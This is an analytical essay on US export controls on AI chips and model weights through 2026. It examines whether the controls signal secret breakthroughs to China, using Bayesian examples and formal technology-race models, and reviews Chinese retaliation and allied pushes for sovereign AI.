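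From the Megaspeed affair, officials learned mainly where chips might have gone and who had been using them. They gained no new reason to think that an AI model was dangerous and no new measurement of the American lead. BIS warned about weapons and cyber-espionage much as it had in January 2025, and it described the new control as "a logical extension" of existing ones, the same phrase it had used for parts of the Diffusion Rule.

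Nvidia went further than BIS on 17 November, when its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, although it had licences to sell them there. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in China in the latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Three days later, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits. BIS was still defending its January policy, so Nvidia could in principle resume shipments without a rule change.

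## What an export control can tell a rival

Rival governments can see US export controls but not the confidential capability reports from American developers that sometimes precede them, so they have to guess at the reasons for the controls. The third premise of the four-step argument is that rivals read these controls as hostile, and the fourth is that they respond by speeding up their own AI development. Theory can show which conditions make each more likely, but not whether either happened.

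### Escalation and the security dilemma

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a study with recommendations for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants". HCSS's *Back to the Brink* applies a similar definition to disputes without fighting, where a state escalates if at least one other state thinks its behaviour has crossed a threshold. By either definition, the United States can escalate a dispute with China without meaning to. *Dangerous Thresholds* calls this inadvertent escalation and distinguishes it from deliberate escalation, which a state uses to gain an advantage or send a warning.

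A rival can be right to see an export control as escalation. Jake Sullivan said in 2022 that the United States wanted as large a lead as possible, so Chinese officials could understand the chip controls correctly and still find them hostile.

A purely protective step can cause the same reaction. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how a state can make others less secure by trying to protect itself, and gives the British navy as an example. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade. Before the First World War, Britain's foreign secretary argued that Germany had no comparable reason to worry, because no naval victory would bring the British closer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that Britain, whatever its intentions, could seize their colonies and merchant ships in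 any quarrel.

Jervis contrasts this with a householder who puts bars on the windows, which should alarm only burglars. A control on model weights is like the bars, since it keeps foreigners from taking something they never had. A chip control is more like the navy, because it deprives Chinese companies of something they were buying and may weaken China. The comparison with window bars is imperfect because the United States can use the models it protects, including for military purposes, so a rival may see the protection as preparation to use an advantage.

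Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited is the main cause of the dilemma. A state that could survive a mistake can wait to see what others do, while one that expects a mistake to be fatal has to react to the first ambiguous sign. He cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country could safely fall behind for a while and supporters expected a catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power will therefore react to weaker evidence than one that considers it an ordinary industry.

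### Inferring a breakthrough from a control

Bars that suddenly appear on a window also suggest that there is something new and valuable inside. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then an army officer, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend a Soviet programme, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short profile. Flerov had helped discover spontaneous fission two years earlier. Another Soviet scientist, Igor Golovin, later said that the lack of any American response to that discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. (JF Ptak Science Books quotes the remark from a history by the physicist Herbert York.)

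Flerov's inference was correct, but the Soviet government didn't rely on it alone. Its intelligence services confirmed the Western work before the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943. A government that suspects a breakthrough in AI would also look for other evidence, so a control may mainly help its spies decide where to look.

A rival can also be wrong about what a control protects. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival who thinks this way may mistake a dispute between a regulator and a company for a government's attempt to hide its own weapon.

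### A worked example

Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an American laboratory has secretly made a breakthrough. It believes the United States would impose a new control 60 percent of the time if there had been a breakthrough and 10 percent of the time if there had not. (All these numbers are invented.) The United States then imposes a control. By Bayes' rule, the rival's new estimate is:

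(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40 percent

The control has made the rival four times as confident that there was a breakthrough, although no official has revealed anything. Without a control, the rival's estimate would have fallen to about 5 percent.

Now suppose the rival knows that American controls often follow lobbying, trade disputes or scandals. It thinks a control would come 40 percent of the time without a breakthrough, and 70 percent of the time with one, since the other causes operate then too:

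(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.07 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 16 percent

The same control now raises the estimate only from 10 to 16 percent. If lobbying and scandal cause many controls, as the third account of American policy holds, a well-informed rival should learn little about models from any one control. This weakens one argument for an escalation reading, but it holds only if the rival knows how Washington works. An analyst who assumes that every American control is part of a careful plan would calculate closer to 40 percent.

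A control also reveals less when the rival already knows about the capability. If the rival's prior estimate is 90 percent and the first set of numbers is otherwise unchanged, the control raises that estimate only to 98 percent.

### From suspicion to a faster race

Even a rival that suspects a breakthrough may not speed up its research. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models the rival's decision. One laboratory finds evidence that its model is dangerous and chooses whether to publish a warning. The warning proves the danger but doesn't reveal how advanced the laboratory is. A competitor that sees the warning then decides whether to bring forward its own research.

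In Ding's numerical example, speeding up is worth 10 to the competitor if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up also lowers the competitor's payoff by 3, and by another 3 because the warning has confirmed that the technology is dangerous. The competitor therefore gains by speeding up only if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced, so neither 40 nor 16 percent would be enough.

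Advanced laboratories in the model lose more when a competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In one version of the example, 70 percent of the laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced, but only 60 percent of those that publish a warning are. A competitor that accounts for this is indifferent between speeding up and not when the share is exactly 60 percent, and in equilibrium it speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings.

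Ding then lets laboratories tell defenders without the competitor's knowledge. The competitor now speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and reporting reduces the risk of an accident more than six times as much as before. This supports confidential reporting to governments, but only if the competitor can't detect the reports. An export control imposed soon after a confidential report would give some of the secret away. Officials could reveal less by delaying the control, but a delay would defeat its purpose if the danger was urgent.

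Some evidence suggests that AI developers respond to hints of a rival's progress. Ding notes that OpenAI began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But Ding writes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule.

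A suspected breakthrough could instead discourage a competitor from investing if the lead looked insurmountable. Ding assumes that the competitor still has a chance to catch up.

### Information in models of technology races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal work on this subject, suggests that competitors who know more about each other take greater risks. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

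Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

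| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams not to know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does so to stay ahead. If both teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

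In the model, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. The table's last column shows this exception to the common summary of the model, which is that more information means more danger.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that the exception is much wider once luck plays a part. In their version, the team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and the size of its advantage depends on the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and an 88 percent chance if it is 20. A state gains more by cutting safety when decisiveness is higher.

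They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, private knowledge becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6. Learning each other's capabilities leads states to compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close, and the calming effect is larger when a small lead counts for little. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, which would make revealing capabilities more dangerous as the race goes on.

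Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up the race. Instead, American planners believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race, but the case only partly fits the model. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

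Both models describe a single decision, so no team can respond to what another does later. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that race over time and stop when they choose. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they race only up to a certain point. If each finds out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if the other had. Finding out faster can also do harm when the firms only partly trust each other, because each may wait for the other to stop first. A later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm that stops cooperating can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Secrecy is often dangerous in these models because cooperation depends on each firm seeing what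 the other is doing.

### Where the models fit badly

These models are about what competitors know of each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, moving from knowing nobody's capability to knowing one's own never makes the race safer. A capability report to the Commerce Department resembles that move only if each country counts as one team, because the report informs the US government about American companies. An American laboratory already knows roughly what its models can do, and it usually decides how carefully to develop them. The official who reads its report learns something new but doesn't set the laboratory's level of safety.

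The models also take information as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that theirs leaves out spying and voluntary disclosure. An export control differs from both because it has its own purpose, and a rival draws an uncertain conclusion from it. It can also change the race directly, as when a chip control lowers the rival's capability and widens the gap between the countries. The models of a single decision leave out this effect because they fix capabilities in advance.

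Armstrong and colleagues also treat enmity as fixed, but the third premise implies that a control can increase it. That would matter even if the rival learned nothing about American models. Under their formulas, if two teams know each other's capabilities and the maximum capability is 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent. A control prompted by a scandal rather than a breakthrough could therefore make a race more dangerous by increasing enmity.

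### A compute line and a named model

A rival would learn different things from the Diffusion Rule's compute line and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. BIS drew the line at a figure the government had already published, for a type of model that didn't yet exist. A rival might think the United States would adopt such a line 50 percent of the time after a secret breakthrough and 40 percent of the time without one. With the earlier prior of 10 percent, seeing the line would raise its estimate of the chance of a secret breakthrough only to 12 percent.

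An order that names one model is much harder to explain without a specific cause. Suppose the chance of such an order is 30 percent after a breakthrough and 2 percent otherwise. The rival's estimate of the chance that a breakthrough has occurred would then rise from 10 percent to more than 60 percent, enough for the rival to speed up in Ding's example.

The Anthropic order probably revealed much less than this, because Anthropic had been advertising Mythos's hacking ability since April. A rival could learn from the order that US officials doubted the safeguards, or that they distrusted Anthropic. It also learned that foreigners could lose access to an American model within hours, which gives it a reason to build its own models even if nobody has made a breakthrough.

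The general rule may alarm a rival more than the emergency order as evidence of American intentions. A worldwide licensing system with a list of favoured partners looks like a strategy, whereas a rival can dismiss an emergency order as a quarrel with one company.

### How controls might reassure a rival

A control could also calm a rival. China would suffer too if criminals or terrorists obtained a model that could break into banks and power grids, so it has some interest in American laboratories guarding their weights. A control that followed a real finding of danger might persuade Chinese developers to be more careful. In Ding's model, confirming the danger makes speeding up less attractive to a competitor, which then speeds up only if its fear of falling behind outweighs that effect.

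Keeping a rival behind can also reduce the shared danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models races between states and finds that a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This result depends heavily on how hostile the states are to each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related research as finding that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A chip control that widened the gap but also increased hostility could therefore make the danger worse.

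Reassurance is also difficult because an aggressive government would give the same assurances as a peaceful one. Patell and Guest explain that a promise of restraint is convincing only if an aggressive state would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and powerful AI could make the gains enormous. A weight control hardly meets this test, because it lets the United States develop and use its own models as before. Patell and Guest add that a country's intentions can change with its leaders. The Diffusion Rule, for example, did not outlast the change of administration, so a rival would have been wrong to rely on it for reassurance.

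Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a bargain that might work better, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side then has something to lose if the bargain collapses. The United States has not offered China such an exchange in its export controls. The licensed sales of H200 chips come closest, but the United States asked for a fee and did not ask China to give up any kind of AI.

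## How China and US allies read the controls

Chinese officials have condemned most American controls on AI chips, but they have rarely said publicly that a control made them worry about what an American model could do. They complain that the controls are too broad, interfere with China's trade with other countries and hold back Chinese companies. These complaints support the third premise of the four-step argument, that rivals read controls as hostile, but they give little support to the idea that a control alarms a rival by hinting at a secret breakthrough. Public statements are weak evidence of private beliefs, though, since a government that feared a breakthrough would have good reason not to say so.

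### The Diffusion Rule

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 13 January 2025, the day BIS announced the rule. *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), a report in the Communist Party-owned Global Times, reports that a spokesperson said the United States was tightening controls on chips, "model parameters" and related items. The ministry objected that the rule extended US law to companies elsewhere and obstructed third countries' normal trade with China, and it promised "necessary measures". It mentioned the control on model weights only in the list of controlled items and did not discuss what the protected models might be able to do.

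In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Guo said the United States had chosen to "split the world into tiers" to maintain its supremacy. He said the real aim was to hold back scientific progress in the developing world, including China. He also mentioned fears of a "new tech Cold War".

The first accusation was close to what American officials had said themselves, since Jake Sullivan had called for as large a lead as possible in 2022. The second was probably meant for the roughly 120 countries in the rule's middle tier, which China hoped to win over.

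Neither ministry discussed BIS's warnings about weapons, although Chinese officials could read them in Chinese. CCID (赛迪智库), a think tank under China's industry ministry, translated most of the rule's preamble as *人工智能扩散框架* ("Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", 2025). The translation includes BIS's claim that AI could help non-experts make biological weapons and explains the threshold of 10^26 operations. CCID sent it to the ministry's leaders, all its departments and local industry authorities.

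But CCID dated the translation 19 May 2025, four months after BIS announced the rule and six days after BIS said it would drop it. The translator added only a short introduction expressing hope that the text would be useful to government departments. If the industry ministry had read the rule as a sign of a secret American breakthrough, it would probably have wanted the details sooner. Other agencies may have been more worried and secretly circulated their own analyses faster.

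### The chip decisions of 2025 and 2026

The end of the Diffusion Rule did little to improve relations, because BIS issued its warning about Huawei's chips on the same day. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, a Chinese specialist's account of the dispute, notes that the two governments had released a joint statement on reducing tariffs the day before. The specialist concedes that the guidance was not formal law but thinks it clearly showed how BIS would enforce its controls. China's Commerce Ministry, which was objecting to the effect on the market for Chinese chips rather than to controls on American models, accused Washington of undermining the truce and threatened legal action against anyone who helped to enforce the warning.

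One of Beijing's strongest reactions came after the United States loosened a control in July 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, and in August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid it. The Financial Times reported that senior leaders were insulted by Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted". In September the regulator told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. By November, according to Reuters, the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips.

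The third premise assumes that tighter controls cause the hostility, so this sequence doesn't fit it well. Lutnick had explained the H20 sales as a way to keep China dependent, which gave Chinese officials reason to see the offer as a trap. A rival can apparently see a looser control as hostile too, if the officials who loosen it describe it that way.

Beijing did not consistently discourage purchases. Nvidia was still selling billions of dollars' worth of licensed chips in China in 2026, so officials must have let many companies buy them. American policy was also inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* observes that in January 2026 the United States reopened H200 sales while Congress debated new limits on renting chips remotely, and calls these "mixed signals".

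### The Anthropic order

Chinese ministries appear to have said little in public about the order of June 2026, although it was the American control most likely to alarm China about an AI capability, because Commerce named two models and acted on a warning about hacking. Five days after the order, Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, answered a question about American technology controls (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2026*, 2026), but it concerned reports that Commerce had delayed blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions. Lin gave the usual reply that the United States was overstretching the concept of national security.

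Chinese scholars noticed the order. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) appeared on 15 June, three days after Lutnick's letter. It discusses the order alongside a long essay on AI policy by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the day before the letter. The paper's title refers to a "New Policy Turn".

China's government may have stayed silent partly because the order took away nothing it could openly claim. Anthropic had never sold Claude in China, as The Next Web (2026) reported on the day of the order. Chinese developers bought access from resellers, sometimes for a tenth of the list price, and Fable's safeguards had already made such workarounds harder. A Chinese state-sponsored group had also used Claude in 2025 to spy on about 30 organisations, and Woodward and Rogoyski relay an estimate that the model did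 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A public complaint would have drawn attention to the resale and the spying, and to the suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which was repeated that weekend in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026).

China imposed new restrictions on American companies on 22 June, ten days after the order, but for another reason. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said it was responding to the Pentagon's expanded list of "Chinese military companies". The Pentagon had added 65 entities to the list on 8 June, four days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs had reached the same conclusion about China's motive from the timing and the choice of targets.

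Chinese officials did discuss American models directly in July, after US officials accused Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 by distilling them. The Commerce Ministry called the threat of sanctions "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The ministry stressed how soon Chinese models appear after American ones, and said that some Chinese models already led the world and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

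The ministry was thus playing down the American lead. This may have been bluster, since British and American tests found Kimi K3 well behind American models at hacking. But if Chinese leaders believed even part of what the ministry said, they had less reason to fear what the United States might be hiding with an export control.

The ministry responded similarly in October, when Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. The ministry called the order discriminatory and attributed the progress of Chinese companies to years of basic research, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It also urged the United States to make good use of the two governments' dialogue on AI.

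### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, and both Chinese ministries responded the next day. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. The accusation of interference was natural, since the rule dealt mostly with data centres outside China.

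The Commerce Ministry was more careful. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a spokesperson said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", and that it hoped to settle the matter through consultation. In January 2025 the ministry had promised measures unconditionally. Diplomatic timing may explain the difference. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that Presidents Xi and Trump were due to meet within days.

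A week later the Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, optics and weapons. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 and suspended it for a year in November 2025. People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension from 28 November to 27 January 2027. Since the ministry extended this concession by only two months, Beijing can soon threaten to restore the ban.

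### Countermeasures and their triggers

China has often answered American restrictions with its own export controls, usually on minerals. The table lists the main measures since 2023. China did not always state its reasons, so some of the triggers are inferred from timing.

| Date | Chinese measure | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | US, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking |
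| 3 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States; stricter checks on graphite | US controls on memory chips and Chinese chip companies, one day earlier |
| February 2025 | Controls on five critical metals | US tariffs |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | US tariffs |
| October 2025 | Rare-earth controls that reached goods made abroad | US extension of its blacklist to subsidiaries |
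| January 2026 | Tighter dual-use controls on exports to Japan | Remarks by Japan's leader about Taiwan |
| 22 June 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to 10 US entities; procurement measures against 46 US companies | The Pentagon's list |
| 5 August 2026 | Tighter controls on drones; sanctions on US organisations; review of imported printers and copiers | US measures over Xinjiang and Chinese electronics |

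The first two measures are the clearest responses to controls on chip technology. None of the measures seems to have been a response to the American control on model weights or to the Anthropic order. China announced no mineral control in the days after the Diffusion Rule. It announced the February controls on five metals, which Mondaq lists in a legal review of 2025, minutes after new American tariffs took effect.

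China's retaliation package of August 2026 was its broadest since it agreed a truce with the United States in October 2025, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026). It came after the Anthropic order and the dispute over Kimi K3, but it mainly targeted organisations that had helped enforce American rules on forced labour and telecommunications. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) describes the package as a response to a series of restrictions on Chinese companies. AI could be among China's grievances, but nothing in the measures points to it.

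Of China's responses, the rare-earth controls of October 2025 most resembled the US controls. China claimed authority over some foreign-made goods that contained as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, much as BIS claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. It also planned to review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses. These controls could have disrupted chip production worldwide.

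Instead, the two governments negotiated, and in November each suspended its newest measures for a year. *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, calls the result a "fragile détente". The Trump administration then held back from new export controls in response to Chinese cyber-espionage because it feared upsetting the truce. The four-step argument doesn't account for a rival's retaliation making a government more cautious about imposing controls.

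China also uses export controls in disputes that have nothing to do with AI. In January 2026, its Ministry of Commerce tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan, citing the Japanese leader's hints at armed intervention over Taiwan (*MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on Tightening Controls on Dual-Use Items Exports to Japan*). A report for the Dutch government by China Kennisnetwerk (2026) traces how export controls grew over a decade from an arms-control tool into a means of keeping strategic economic advantages, and gives China a central role in that change. Beijing would probably have built its export control system even without the US chip controls, although the United States gave it examples to copy.

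### China's limits on its own AI

China restricted some exports of AI technology more than four years before the Diffusion Rule. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms and some speech technology to its list of restricted exports, shortly after President Trump ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with China's technology export rules.

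China doesn't seem to have copied the American control on weights. Its leading developers still publish their models' weights, and Moonshot planned to release those of Kimi K3 in July 2026, six weeks after the Anthropic order. Free publication helps Chinese companies win users abroad. Its continuation suggests that Beijing did not conclude from the American controls that it had to restrict its best models.

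### What the controls started and what they sped up

China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before BIS issued its first broad chip rule in October 2022. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 its "Made in China 2025" plan set a target of making 70 percent of core components and materials at home by 2025. In 2017 the government said it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Huawei released its first Ascend chip for training AI in 2019. In July 2022, analysts found that the Chinese company SMIC was already making chips with 7-nanometre-class features.

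But October 2022 is a poor baseline, because American restrictions on particular Chinese buyers began earlier. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips for China's largest supercomputers. A year later China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built entirely with Chinese processors. The control made that machine more important, but its designers had been developing the processor family for years. In 2018 BIS cut off the telecommunications company ZTE, and in 2019 it blacklisted Huawei. These shocks probably persuaded Chinese leaders that they could not rely on American suppliers.

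The size of the national fund allows a rough estimate of how much the later controls added. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second (2019) and 344 billion in its third (2024). The second phase was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same percentage, it would have been:

204 × 1.47 ≈ 300 billion yuan

The actual figure was about 15 percent higher. The estimate is crude because it relies on a single earlier interval that already includes the reaction to ZTE and Huawei, and because it leaves out local subsidies and private investment. But most of the growth was in line with what China was already doing, and the estimate does not show a sudden change of course after 2022.

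The controls probably had a larger effect on buyers. Chinese internet companies had little reason to use Huawei's chips while they could get better ones from Nvidia. The controls gave them a reason to rewrite their software for a worse chip, which a subsidy can't easily do, even if it can pay for a factory. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He was campaigning against the controls at the time, but a decline is plausible.

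*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to govern AI through chips, had already listed decoupling among the risks, along with smuggling and evasion. China Daily quoted experts in January 2025 who expected the Diffusion Rule to push Chinese companies to put more resources into domestic chips. Global Times quoted a telecommunications analyst who went further, saying that Chinese network operators and some computing centres already used domestic chips almost exclusively. This claim is hard to reconcile with the ministry's complaints about harm, or with Nvidia's later requests to sell millions of chips to Chinese customers.

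The controls may have made China try harder and still have slowed it down. Chinese chip manufacturers have more money and customers but worse equipment, because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips. Chinese AI developers want to build better models, but the chip controls reduce their supply of the computing power they need.

### The cases for and against escalation

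People who blame the controls for escalation can point to December 2024, when China banned exports of three minerals to the United States one day after a new American chip rule. Ten months later, China copied the most aggressive feature of American export law by applying its rare-earth controls to goods made abroad. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how governments now impose such controls unilaterally and even bargain over them in trade deals. In this account, the United States taught China to use supply chains as weapons and gave Huawei a protected market that will keep financing better chips even if every American control is lifted. Believing Sullivan's statement about the American lead would have been enough to make Chinese leaders respond this way, even if they feared no particular model.

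The opposing argument is that China would have done nearly all of this without the controls. Its plans for chips and AI predate them, and funding since 2022 has mostly continued an earlier trend. When the United States offered chips again in 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them, which suggests it wanted independence more than access. Many of its countermeasures were responses to tariffs, blacklists or disputes over Taiwan. Chinese AI companies also have commercial reasons to develop AI quickly. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on computing over three years. This was a month after the Diffusion Rule, but also a month after DeepSeek's R1 showed how well a Chinese model could perform.

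The evidence for escalation is stronger for minerals and chips than for AI models. China clearly retaliated against some chip controls, and those controls probably sped up its switch to domestic chips. Its refusal of the H20 could also be a result of the earlier controls, since a buyer that has lost its supply once has good reason to seek independence. There is much less evidence that any Chinese laboratory trained a model sooner, or took more risks, because of an American control. Even if one did, nothing in the public record suggests that secret knowledge of American models was the cause.

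### Allies and the push for sovereign AI

China and America's partners both objected to the Diffusion Rule mainly because it limited their access to chips. The partners, however, could get most of what they wanted by lobbying, and BIS dropped the rule after four months.

The Anthropic order worried them for a different reason. It showed that even close allies could lose access within hours to a product they were already using. According to GMT8 Press' *EU Commission spokesperson* (2026), the European Commission said on 14 June that it was assessing the practical effects, and stressed that such measures should not discriminate against partners. It also noted that the newest models helped defend networks.

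Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey in Britain, argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. An attempt cost about £65. If attackers can use such models and defenders can lose them overnight, depending on a foreign supplier is a security problem. But Woodward and Rogoyski consider the problem mostly a future one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

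Woodward and Rogoyski think few countries can achieve the obvious remedy, "sovereign AI" (AI that a country controls itself), for frontier models. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used for these models, and the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that can just afford to train a leading model today would need 8 to 43 times as much money three years from now.

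They recommend several cheaper steps. Governments could negotiate guarantees of access with the United States, run models on domestic computers, pool resources with their neighbours and train more specialists. They could also keep open-weight models in reserve and improve basic security. Each step protects against a different danger. A guarantee might have prevented the shutdown of June 2026, but only if Washington had kept its word. Domestic computers would not have helped anyone whose model ran on Anthropic's servers. A downloaded open-weight model would have kept working, though less well than Fable.

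The order may have helped Chinese developers by making American products less reliable. Four days later, Gordon (2026) suggested in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that it could greatly increase the use of open models, including those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. This would strengthen China's AI companies even if Beijing made no decision to race harder.

It is too early to tell how far the order changed allied budgets. European governments, like China's, had begun investing in AI before the order. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres, and Britain and Canada already had programmes for domestic computing power. The order gave supporters of such spending a much better example to cite, but it did not lower the cost of a frontier model.

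Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the reserve of open-weight models is "more politically exposed" than people usually assume. The best ones are Chinese, and by October 2026 the United States had barred its civilian agencies from using Chinese AI. An ally that adopts Kimi K3 as insurance against US restrictions could face American pressure to remove it. The ally would also depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new versions, although neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch off the copy it already had.
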